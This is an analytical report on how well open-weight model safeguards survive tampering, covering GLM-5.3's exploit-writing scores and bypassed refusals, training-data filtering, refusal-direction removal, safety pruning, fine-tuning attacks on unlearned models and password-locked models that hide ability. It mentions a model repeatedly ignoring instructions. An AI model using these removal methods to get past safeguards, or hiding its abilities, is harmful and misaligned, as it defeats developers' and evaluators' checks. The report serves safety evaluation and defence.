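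Z.ai does not mention safety tests, safeguards or altered versions in the GLM-5.3 model card, although it had delayed the release for a safety evaluation. The card does include the software settings for more than a dozen benchmarks and the precautions Z.ai took to stop the model cheating. The technical report it cites is about GLM-5 and dates from February, six months before GLM-5.3. Press accounts of the announcement don't mention a test of the model without safeguards either, though Z.ai may have run one privately during the delay.

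The capability scores are still useful for judging misuse. A model that writes working exploits in a benchmark is evidently not refusing, so refusals probably lowered these scores very little, and S0, the score of the released model, should be close to S1, the score after removing refusals. Z.ai therefore disclosed more about its model's dangerous abilities than Thinking Machines did about Inkling's, even though only Thinking Machines reported a study of altered models.

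### Which safeguards come with the weights

Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection to GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai designed the protections to allow legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity and authorised security testing.

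Most of these protections depend on Z.ai running the model. The table separates them by where they operate.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Training to reject malicious tasks | In the weights | It comes with the model, but users can remove it |
| Screening of risky requests | In software around the model | It protects only services that choose to run it |
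| Monitoring of the model's work | In software around the model | Z.ai receives no record of private use |
| Extra features for vetted partners only | In Z.ai's access rules | Z.ai cannot control who uses the downloaded model |

Companies building products on GLM-5.3 might welcome the screening software if Z.ai published it. But the trained refusals are the only safeguard against an attacker who has their own copy of the model, so how hard they are to remove matters more than how many layers of protection Z.ai's service has.

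This also limits what the two weeks could achieve. If Z.ai spent them improving its screening and monitoring, the work made its own service safer but not the downloadable version. If it spent them on more refusal training, the released weights may have become harder to misuse through ordinary requests. Z.ai has not published the model's refusal rates before and after this work, so outsiders cannot tell how much the delay improved it.

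Many people who alter GLM-5.3 may have no malicious intent. Its Hugging Face page lists three fine-tuned versions, 37 quantized (lower-precision) versions and about 410,000 downloads in a month. Because quantization can impair safeguards, results from testing only the original model may not apply to the versions that many people will use.

### Three ExploitBench scores for the same model

The blog post *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the CAISI and Anthropic assessments. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure. On ExploitGym it scored 9.4%, against 44.4% for the best US result. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 mainly with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model it had shared only with selected defenders because of the model's hacking ability.

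Both assessors ran ExploitBench, as Z.ai had. In Anthropic's version, the model had to build a complete exploit for a known bug in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The three sets of results look very different.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (best closed model listed) | Partial credit, combined over three rounds |
| CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US result) | Partial credit, best of three attempts |
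| Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | 56 of 410 (13.7%), Claude Mythos Preview | Complete exploits only, every attempt counted |

The scoring explains most of the difference between Anthropic's low percentages and the other two. A model that gets halfway through a task twice and finishes it on the third try would earn full marks under CAISI's method but one success in three under Anthropic's. CAISI's score is more useful for assessing an attacker who can keep trying, and Anthropic's for estimating how often a single unattended run succeeds.

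The rest of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of comparison model. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly level with a model it had announced in April, while CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models available by September. A Chinese model released in August that matched an American one from April would be about four months behind, which is also CAISI's estimate.

GLM-5.3 had six fewer successes than Mythos Preview in 410 attempts, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 2.3 points, so the difference would be well within chance. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so many of the attempts were probably repeats of the same task, which makes the real uncertainty larger. Anthropic's figures support the claim that the two models performed similarly on this test, but they don't establish which was better.

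Anthropic's second test had 100 tasks, based on flaws in open-source projects, that required the model to take full control of how a program ran. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic interpreted the rise from zero as crossing a threshold. A handful of successes is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the sharp rise on Z.ai's own exploitation tests.

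Anthropic's researchers also worked with the models directly. One ran GLM-5.3 for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack on Chrome from a known bug. Its run took eight hours and 20 minutes of a person's time, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Anthropic chose these individual demonstrations, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. They also show how little time a skilled person had to spend, which the benchmarks leave out.

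Later tests support the main finding on capability. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular also reported that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October and found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

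Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier vary with the tests in the index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models but puts it further behind than CAISI does. CAISI (2026) had found that GLM-5.3's predecessor had hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Defenders thus have perhaps half a year after a hacking ability appears in a closed model before it appears in one that anyone can modify.

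### How well the safeguards held

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which presents Anthropic's results, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Only the 100% result came from a model with altered weights, so people can often get past the refusals without changing the weights. According to Vonk's second-hand account, removing the safeguards cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

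Anthropic tried each variant 50 times, according to Vonk. For a single set of 50 trials, a result of 64% is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 77%. More important than the exact figures, even the least successful technique worked more often than not.

Vonk also reports that the altered model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. By the method of Dombrowski and colleagues, a rise in compliance from under 10% to at least 88% multiplies effective dangerous capability by at least 8.8 if accuracy stays the same. Science questions are an imperfect check on whether the model kept its hacking skills, and rerunning the exploitation tests on the altered version would test this more directly.

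Fasano and colleagues write that the same techniques did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. But Vonk notes that Anthropic's service allows only one of the three techniques. That one failed against Claude, and the other two require more control than customers have. These restrictions are a real advantage against misuse, since they also apply to criminals. However, the comparison does not show that Claude's refusals would last longer than GLM-5.3's if someone had the weights of both.

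Anthropic's statement that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" is harsher than Anthropic's own results justify. The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, so it had a safeguard against casual misuse. It lacked one that would stop a determined attacker, but no developer of a leading open-weight model has yet shown that its refusals can do that. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release.

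### What a test in August would have told readers

If Z.ai had published a tampering evaluation with the weights, users and defenders would have known at once that the model's refusals could be removed. Instead, they waited about a month for Anthropic's figures, while other people were already sharing modified copies. A company deciding how urgently to fix its software could have planned from the first day for attackers using a version of GLM-5.3 that complied with every request. The test would have cost a few thousand dollars, a trivial sum for a developer of Z.ai's size.

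Such a test would also have helped assess the two-week delay. Z.ai could have compared the 14 August version with the hardened one, both as released and with refusals removed, to show whether its extra work survived tampering. If the altered models complied equally often, the delay's main value was the head start it gave defenders, and Z.ai could have chosen its length on that basis.

Z.ai could not easily have argued, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did for their releases, that existing open models were already about as dangerous. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, an open model released a month earlier. These scores come from the models as released, so they do not measure the exact marginal gain. But they suggest that publishing GLM-5.3 gave attackers a substantial new ability to build exploits, and Z.ai would have needed to argue that the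 benefits to defenders outweighed that risk.

Anthropic's test leaves out S2, the model's score after further training in a dangerous field. S2 is worth measuring here because Z.ai raised its own model's ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4% by changing only the post-training, whereas OpenAI had hardly improved gpt-oss by training it on hacking challenges. Anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights and enough money, data and skill could in principle have attempted something similar. A test of GLM-5.2 that only removed its refusals would have missed this potential.

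Whether the same base model can improve much more is unknown. Z.ai may have used up the easy gains, or another round of training may produce a further jump. An attacker would struggle to match Z.ai's practice environments and computing budget, though a well-resourced group might manage it. A published S2 result would have given defenders a rough idea of how much more capable the downloaded model could become.

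### The case for publishing, and Anthropic's interest

Z.ai does not appear to have replied publicly to either assessment. It made its case for publishing at the launch, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not only the customers of a few closed-model companies. It wrote on X that an open world "must also have an open shield". Baptista and Chen describe Z.ai's argument as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

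GLM-5.3 has practical uses for defenders. Z.ai published a ledger of the 2,436 vulnerabilities, which eWeek says includes flaws in parts of the Linux kernel and in Apache projects. It also launched OpenVuln, a code-scanning service that uses GLM-5.3. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) points out that the model could give companies a cheaper way to look for hidden bugs. Companies that download it can also scan confidential code on their own hardware, though the model is too large for an ordinary computer.

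Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities can also help defenders. Anthropic's restricted programme used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so large-scale defensive work is possible under limited access, but only for teams that Anthropic selects. An open release gives the model to the other teams, but also to anyone who wants to attack the software they maintain, and attackers need to find only one unfixed flaw.

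Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of GLM-5.3, because it sells access to closed models and Z.ai offers a cheap alternative. Vonk observes that Anthropic's post ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, a request that can be sincere and also serve the company's interests.

This conflict of interest matters little for the capability findings, because CAISI, Irregular, the Japanese institute and Z.ai all reported strong hacking results. It matters more for the bypass rates, which come from Anthropic alone. The modified copies that appeared online are consistent with those rates but don't confirm the exact numbers. Under the MIT licence, any laboratory with the hardware to run the model can repeat the test without Z.ai's permission.

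## Deep Ignorance, a research release with long fine-tuning tests

In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released a set of small language models trained on data filtered to leave very little text about biological threats. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers, the models still scored below an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Two defences added after training failed much sooner. However, the filtered models could use dangerous information included in their prompts.

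### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning can uncover knowledge that refusal training only hides, but if the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it. That is the reason for filtering the pretraining data, which means removing documents before training starts. (It is unrelated to the filters that screen a finished model's inputs and outputs.)

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. A keyword search flagged every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from papers on threat-related biology. A small classifier could then screen the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed everything flagged, about 8% of the web documents and 9% of a final, more scientific batch. The "weak" filter differed only in the final batch, where it used the classifier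 and removed about 5%.

The keyword search caught 98% of the relevant documents in a varied labelled set, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter, with the classifier running throughout, added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Because only the data differed, the researchers could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter.

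They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 items that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version that hid the options from the model and checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

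| Model, before any tampering | Options shown | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, describes the best results as near random chance, which is true only when the answer options are hidden. With the options shown, the filtered models still scored nine or ten points above chance, through either leftover knowledge or skill at guessing. Their general ability hardly changed.

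The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable either. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size, scored 64.6% with the options shown. The release therefore gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, but the unfiltered model's limited knowledge also left little room to measure the effect of filtering. With the options hidden, that model scored only 11 points above chance.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

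For comparison, the researchers added two defences to the finished unfiltered model. The first, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal activations. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to withstand it.

Deep Ignorance then fine-tuned its models for up to 10,000 steps on 24,453 biology papers, in two passes through the collection. Two of the four runs changed all the weights, and the other two changed only a small added set. The choice of papers favoured the attacker, because WMDP-Bio drew questions from the same collection. The models had no refusal training to remove, so the attack measured how much knowledge further training in the dangerous field could add.

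Every model's score rose. According to EleutherAI, circuit breaking failed after minor tampering, and the score returned to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models still scored noticeably below that level at the end. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the defences added afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute repeats this figure and ranks data curation among the two most important techniques for open-weight models, though its staff co-wrote the study.

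The tenfold figure is a minimum because the attack ended at step 10,000, before the filtered models had caught up. If another defence fails after k steps, filtering lasted at least 10,000/k times as long. However, this measure ignores partial recovery, so a model that had regained most of the missing knowledge would still count as resistant. EleutherAI claims "resistance" rather than "robustness" because it does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

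A stronger attack might also have worked faster. In a side experiment, a small change to the training schedule made fine-tuning slightly more effective.

Later work at EleutherAI gives limited further support. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the same papers, and report that it did not exceed the unfiltered models. This attack was shorter, however, and the filtered model may still have matched the unfiltered ones. They also traced which tokens had taught the model most, and found that leaving out the most influential 10% hurt its test performance about 21 times as much as leaving out a random 10%. Token count is therefore only a loose measure of how much useful material an attacker has to collect.

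When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on threat-related questions did not change.

The researchers also attacked the models' activations directly. Filtering resisted these attacks better when the answer options were hidden, and circuit breaking with adversarial training resisted them better when the options were shown. The researchers did not test pruning.

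Deep Ignorance describes its fine-tuning tests much more fully than any developer of a large model has. O'Brien and colleagues published 18 models, their code and the main settings of the attacks, but withheld the documents that the filter had removed. They also reported that training models on deliberately false biology did not improve on filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on threat-related questions. Outsiders can repeat or strengthen the attacks, as EleutherAI has invited them to do. O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI's study of gpt-oss does not give the number of examples or training steps. EleutherAI could be more open because it was releasing weak models for research and had no product to protect.

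### What filtering leaves in place

A model can answer a question from its weights or from text in its prompt, and filtering affects only what is in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested how models use text in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The models answered the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt.

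The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts and nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which presents a related way of removing knowledge during training, states that its own method is likely to have the same weakness.

Fine-tuning tests alone would have missed this, however long they ran. They measure what a model can recall after more training, without giving it any documents. A model could fail every such test and still read a paper, pick out the relevant facts and explain them. Many people now run models with web search, so a test without documents or search leaves out a common way of using them.

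Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering from the abstracts, because circuit breaking disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up, even if the answer is in the prompt. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts. Someone who can either fine-tune a model or supply it with abstracts can usually do both.

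O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, since a person who can search for the information could read it without the model. This is convincing for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so for a novice who needs a model to combine and explain dozens of technical papers. The experiment cannot show how much a model would help such a novice, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert holding the right abstract, and the testers always supplied it.

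Filtering also does little to reduce a model's tendency to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance, and it was more vulnerable to attacks that put a series of examples in the prompt. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience.

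### Why filtering seemed to do less for gpt-oss

OpenAI's halving of some biology data had no substantial effect on gpt-oss, most likely because it was a much milder measure. O'Brien and colleagues removed almost every document that mentioned their keywords, including much harmless biology.

The differences between the tests also favoured the EleutherAI filter. Its keywords came from the collection of papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, so the filter was unusually well matched to that test. OpenAI used a wider range of tests, some of which depend more on laboratory troubleshooting than on isolated facts. A filter matched to one test may do less well on others.

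OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini was also less precise than the one by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained matching models with and without the filter. Research on Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, also lacks a matching model to show the effect of leaving viral genomes out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's activations still contained information about how dangerous influenza viruses are. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without filtering.

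Model size might also matter. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the EleutherAI models, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

### Weaker results on smaller models in 2026

Two 2026 studies tested filtering on smaller models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their results support the idea of filtering but cast doubt on how widely the tenfold advantage applies.

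Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. Removing whole documents worsened the largest model's prediction of medical text as much as a 30-fold cut in training compute would have. Removing individual medical words and phrases had the effect of a more than 7,000-fold cut. This is evidence against the idea that size alone defeats filtering, although the largest model was still far smaller than gpt-oss.

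Fine-tuning undid much of the advantage. Models trained on filtered documents, the approach O'Brien and colleagues used, needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training. Models trained with word-level removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found document filtering even weaker. Their largest model, with about one billion parameters, caught up after 100,000 tokens of medical text. Filtering worked better when they also paused pretraining at intervals to train the model against some of the removed documents. That model took 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many, but still only 0.01% of its pretraining tokens.

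These results seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which fine-tuning on 305 million tokens was not enough to undo document filtering. Model size explains little of the difference, because even as a share of pretraining data, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* was more than 100 times as long as the one that undid filtering in *DETER*.

The measure of success probably explains more. The two newer studies counted fine-tuning as successful once a model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one. A model can improve at this by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, without learning many facts. Similarly, in the Evo 2 study, fine-tuning on influenza sequences quickly made the model better at predicting them but hardly improved its estimates of how dangerous a virus was. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions, which are closer to what an attacker wants, so its result is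 more relevant to misuse. The result still needs repeating on a larger model with a harder test.

### What an attack would cost

The computing for the attack was cheap. O'Brien and colleagues report that it took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. If the 17 hours covered only one of the four runs, the total would be about $540. For the same number of training tokens, cost rises roughly in proportion to model size, so a model 100 times as large might cost $14,000 a run. The researchers say that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", since anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more.

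The researchers expect good training data to be the harder thing to obtain. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. The $200,000 figure overstates the cost of collecting papers because it also covers writing the test questions. The papers in this experiment came from PubMed, a public database. Truly dangerous material would be harder to find and check, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

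Filtering therefore protects best against people with little data or expertise, who may not know what to look for. Someone who already has the right paper can easily put it in the prompt.

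## Steering and pruning experiments

Steering and pruning can remove most of a model's refusals with little compute, but developers' release documents rarely mention either. Most of the evidence comes from academic experiments on smaller or older models. Removing a single pattern from the activations sharply reduced refusals in 13 chat models, and deleting less than 3% of the weights did the same in Llama 2. When a defence had suppressed knowledge, fine-tuning usually recovered more of it than steering or pruning did. No method worked best in every comparison, and some alterations damaged the model so badly that its score was meaningless.

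### Removing a direction linked to refusal

A model's activations for one token at one layer form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers had already linked directions in this space to concepts such as truth, sentiment and humour. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

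"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes how to find a direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. The researchers gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At different points in the model, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, which gave them many candidate directions. They kept the one that controlled refusals best with little change to other behaviour.

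To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that points along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and r̂ · x measures how far x extends along it. In two dimensions, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then r̂ · x = 2 and x′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along r̂, and the part perpendicular to r̂ is unchanged.

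Arditi and colleagues applied this formula throughout each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and removing the direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding the direction increased refusals. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

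Making the same change permanently in the weights gives mathematically identical results. The edit did little harm to general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on a broad knowledge exam, a science test and a set of school maths problems changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of these models. The researchers suggest that this is because its questions on stereotypes and conspiracies are similar to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

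For Llama 2 70B, the method's success depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The edited model produced harmful answers to 4.4% of requests in HarmBench, a standard test, with the default system prompt and 62.9% without it. The edited Qwen 72B produced harmful answers to 78% to 79% of requests either way. Anyone running their own copy can leave the system prompt out, so a developer who tested only the default setup would have missed most of the risk from Llama 2.

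Later researchers have kept the method but made the explanation more complex. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of refusals in multiple-choice tests, uses the same kind of averaging and removal formula on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 sets of refusals. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals caused by missing abilities or vague requests. Removing a direction also left some components of refusal in place.

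*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two further corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, so a model can comply with a request that it internally represents as harmful.

Steering a model by removing one direction may leave other causes of refusal in place, so testers need to report refusal rates after steering as well as after fine-tuning.

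### Deleting the weights behind refusals

Pruning for safety research differs from pruning to save money. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that a model needs only for refusals, using two Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The researchers first scored every weight by how much deleting it would affect the model's refusals of harmful requests. The score for a weight w is the size of w multiplied by the slope of the model's error with respect to w, which approximates how much the error would change if w were set to zero. They then scored the same weights on ordinary instructions. Some weights ranked high on both lists, because a model has to understand a request before it can decline it. The researchers kept those weights and deleted the ones that ranked high only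 for refusals.

They also tried a second version, which removes patterns spread across many weights. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. General accuracy is the average of six standard tests.

| Removed from the model | Harmful requests not refused | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 0% in ordinary use | 58% |
| Under 3% of weights, important for refusals only | Nearly 100%, with or without adversarial methods | Above 50% |
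| Under 1% of weights, important for refusals only | Nearly 100% with adversarial methods | Above 53% |
| A few patterns important for refusals only | 71% in ordinary use, 91–97% with adversarial methods | 58% |
| The top weights for refusals, including those needed for other work | Nearly 100% | About 35% |

Wei and colleagues describe the loss of general ability from their targeted deletions as mild. That fits the version that removed patterns, which kept its full 58%, but is less clear for the 3% deletion. Three of the six tests offer two answer choices and three offer four, so guessing would average about 37.5%. A model that fell from 58% to 50% would have lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

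The model in the last row of the table is broken, since its score of 35% is no better than chance. It appears to comply with every harmful request because the researchers counted any reply without typical refusal phrases, including nonsense, as a successful attack. Arditi and colleagues reduced this problem by also having a separate model judge whether each answer was harmful.

Damage to a model can therefore make a safety test overstate the model's compliance and understate how capable an attacker's more careful version would be. A developer could prune a model crudely, see a low score on a biology test and wrongly conclude that the model was safe. Testers can catch the error by running general tests on the altered model and reading a sample of its answers.

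Pruning doesn't always weaken safeguards. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that mattered least for refusals, the model became slightly more resistant to some attacks. Deleting 10% of weights at random reduced both its accuracy and its safety. A pruned model's safety thus depends on which weights were removed, and test results for one pruned model are weak evidence about another.

The same study shows why fine-tuning needs a separate test. The researchers froze the weights most important for refusals, so that training could not change them, and then fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. Even with about two-thirds of the weights frozen, the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse rose to 85% after training on 50 examples, compared with 91% when no weights were frozen. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safeguards. Protecting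 the weights that pruning identifies would therefore not stop someone with a small training set from weakening the model's refusals.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues compared the methods on a much larger scale. They asked how well models withstand tampering, and whether evaluators can use tampering to anticipate the risk from prompts that nobody has invented yet. The second question applies to closed models too.

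The main experiment tested eight methods of unlearning, which is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. The researchers used these methods to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They saved eight versions from each training run and added one public model, for a total of 65 models.

Each model then faced eleven attacks. Five used only prompts. Two of these searched for effective wording using the model's gradients, two used other automated searches, and one used a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. Two attacks disturbed the model's activations. The other four changed its weights. One pruned 15% of them, one fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers in different ways. Each attack had to apply the same change to every question, so it could not push the model towards the right letter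 on each one.

The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version from each method. Fluency is the score on a test of longer answers, measured before any attack.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
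| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

After circuit breaking, tampering raised the model's score by 40 points, while the best prompt raised it by only two. The knowledge was still in the weights, but the prompts did not elicit it, so testing with prompts alone would make circuit breaking look excellent.

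TAR appears to be the strongest defence against tampering, but its fluency score of 1.2 means the model could barely write. Its low score after tampering is therefore poor evidence that TAR can protect a useful model. Gradient difference's fluency score was nearly as low, yet fine-tuning restored its biology score to 67%. Poor fluency does not guarantee a low score on multiple-choice questions, so testers need to check both.

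Fine-tuning was the most effective attack and needed little training. The main results used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, although the appendix lists runs of up to 50 steps and 400 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those examples came from biology papers the researchers had classed as harmless, so the training probably uncovered knowledge the model already had.

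### Predicting attacks that nobody has seen

Che and colleagues tested whether tampering could stand in for unknown prompts by treating the five prompt attacks as if an evaluator had never seen them. The better of the two kinds of biology fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that the researchers building the defences could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

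An evaluator who used the fine-tuning score as a ceiling would have been wrong for five of the 65 models. The score is useful as a cautious estimate but not reliable enough to be a guarantee. The 65 models are far from independent, because nearly all are successive versions from eight training runs on one base model. The failure rate could be quite different for another developer's model.

The success of pruning and the activation attacks tended to correlate with that of the prompt attacks, so they helped identify which models were weak. This was true even where they recovered less than fine-tuning did and so underestimated how much knowledge a model contained. Most of these correlations were weaker for the Institute's private attack, but pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still correlated clearly with it.

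Adding tampering results to prompt results also modestly improved predictions of the worst prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering results did not consistently help predict how well prompts would do on average. The researchers think their experiment may understate the value of tampering results, because the prompt attacks resembled one another more than a truly new attack would resemble them.

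The predictions were even weaker when the subject of the test changed. Success in recovering WMDP-Bio answers was a poor predictor of the same models' performance on the Institute's own biology evaluation. A developer therefore can't assume that a tampering result on one set of questions carries over to another.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of nine models trained or altered for different levels of refusal. The exception was an "uncensored" model that already complied with harmful requests. But fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack, so the upper bound it was supposed to set was too low for more sophisticated prompts.

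Che and colleagues tested only one form of pruning, a general method used to compress models. Wei and colleagues' method, which targets the weights behind refusals, might have recovered more from the nine refusal-trained models. It would be less suited to the unlearned models, which had no particular set of refusals to remove.

### Models with abilities hidden on purpose

Normally nobody knows a model's true ability, so testers cannot tell how much they missed. Researchers get round this by hiding an ability themselves. They can then measure the share that an alteration recovers:

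recovered share = (score after alteration − hidden score) ÷ (true score − hidden score)

Suppose a model scores 60% normally and 20% while its ability is hidden. If fine-tuning raises the score to 50%, it has recovered three-quarters of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password, on tasks that included programming, maths and finding mistakes in code.

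For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a full solution. Training on one type of problem also recovered ability on others, including some locked behind different passwords. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered much of the ability in many cases.

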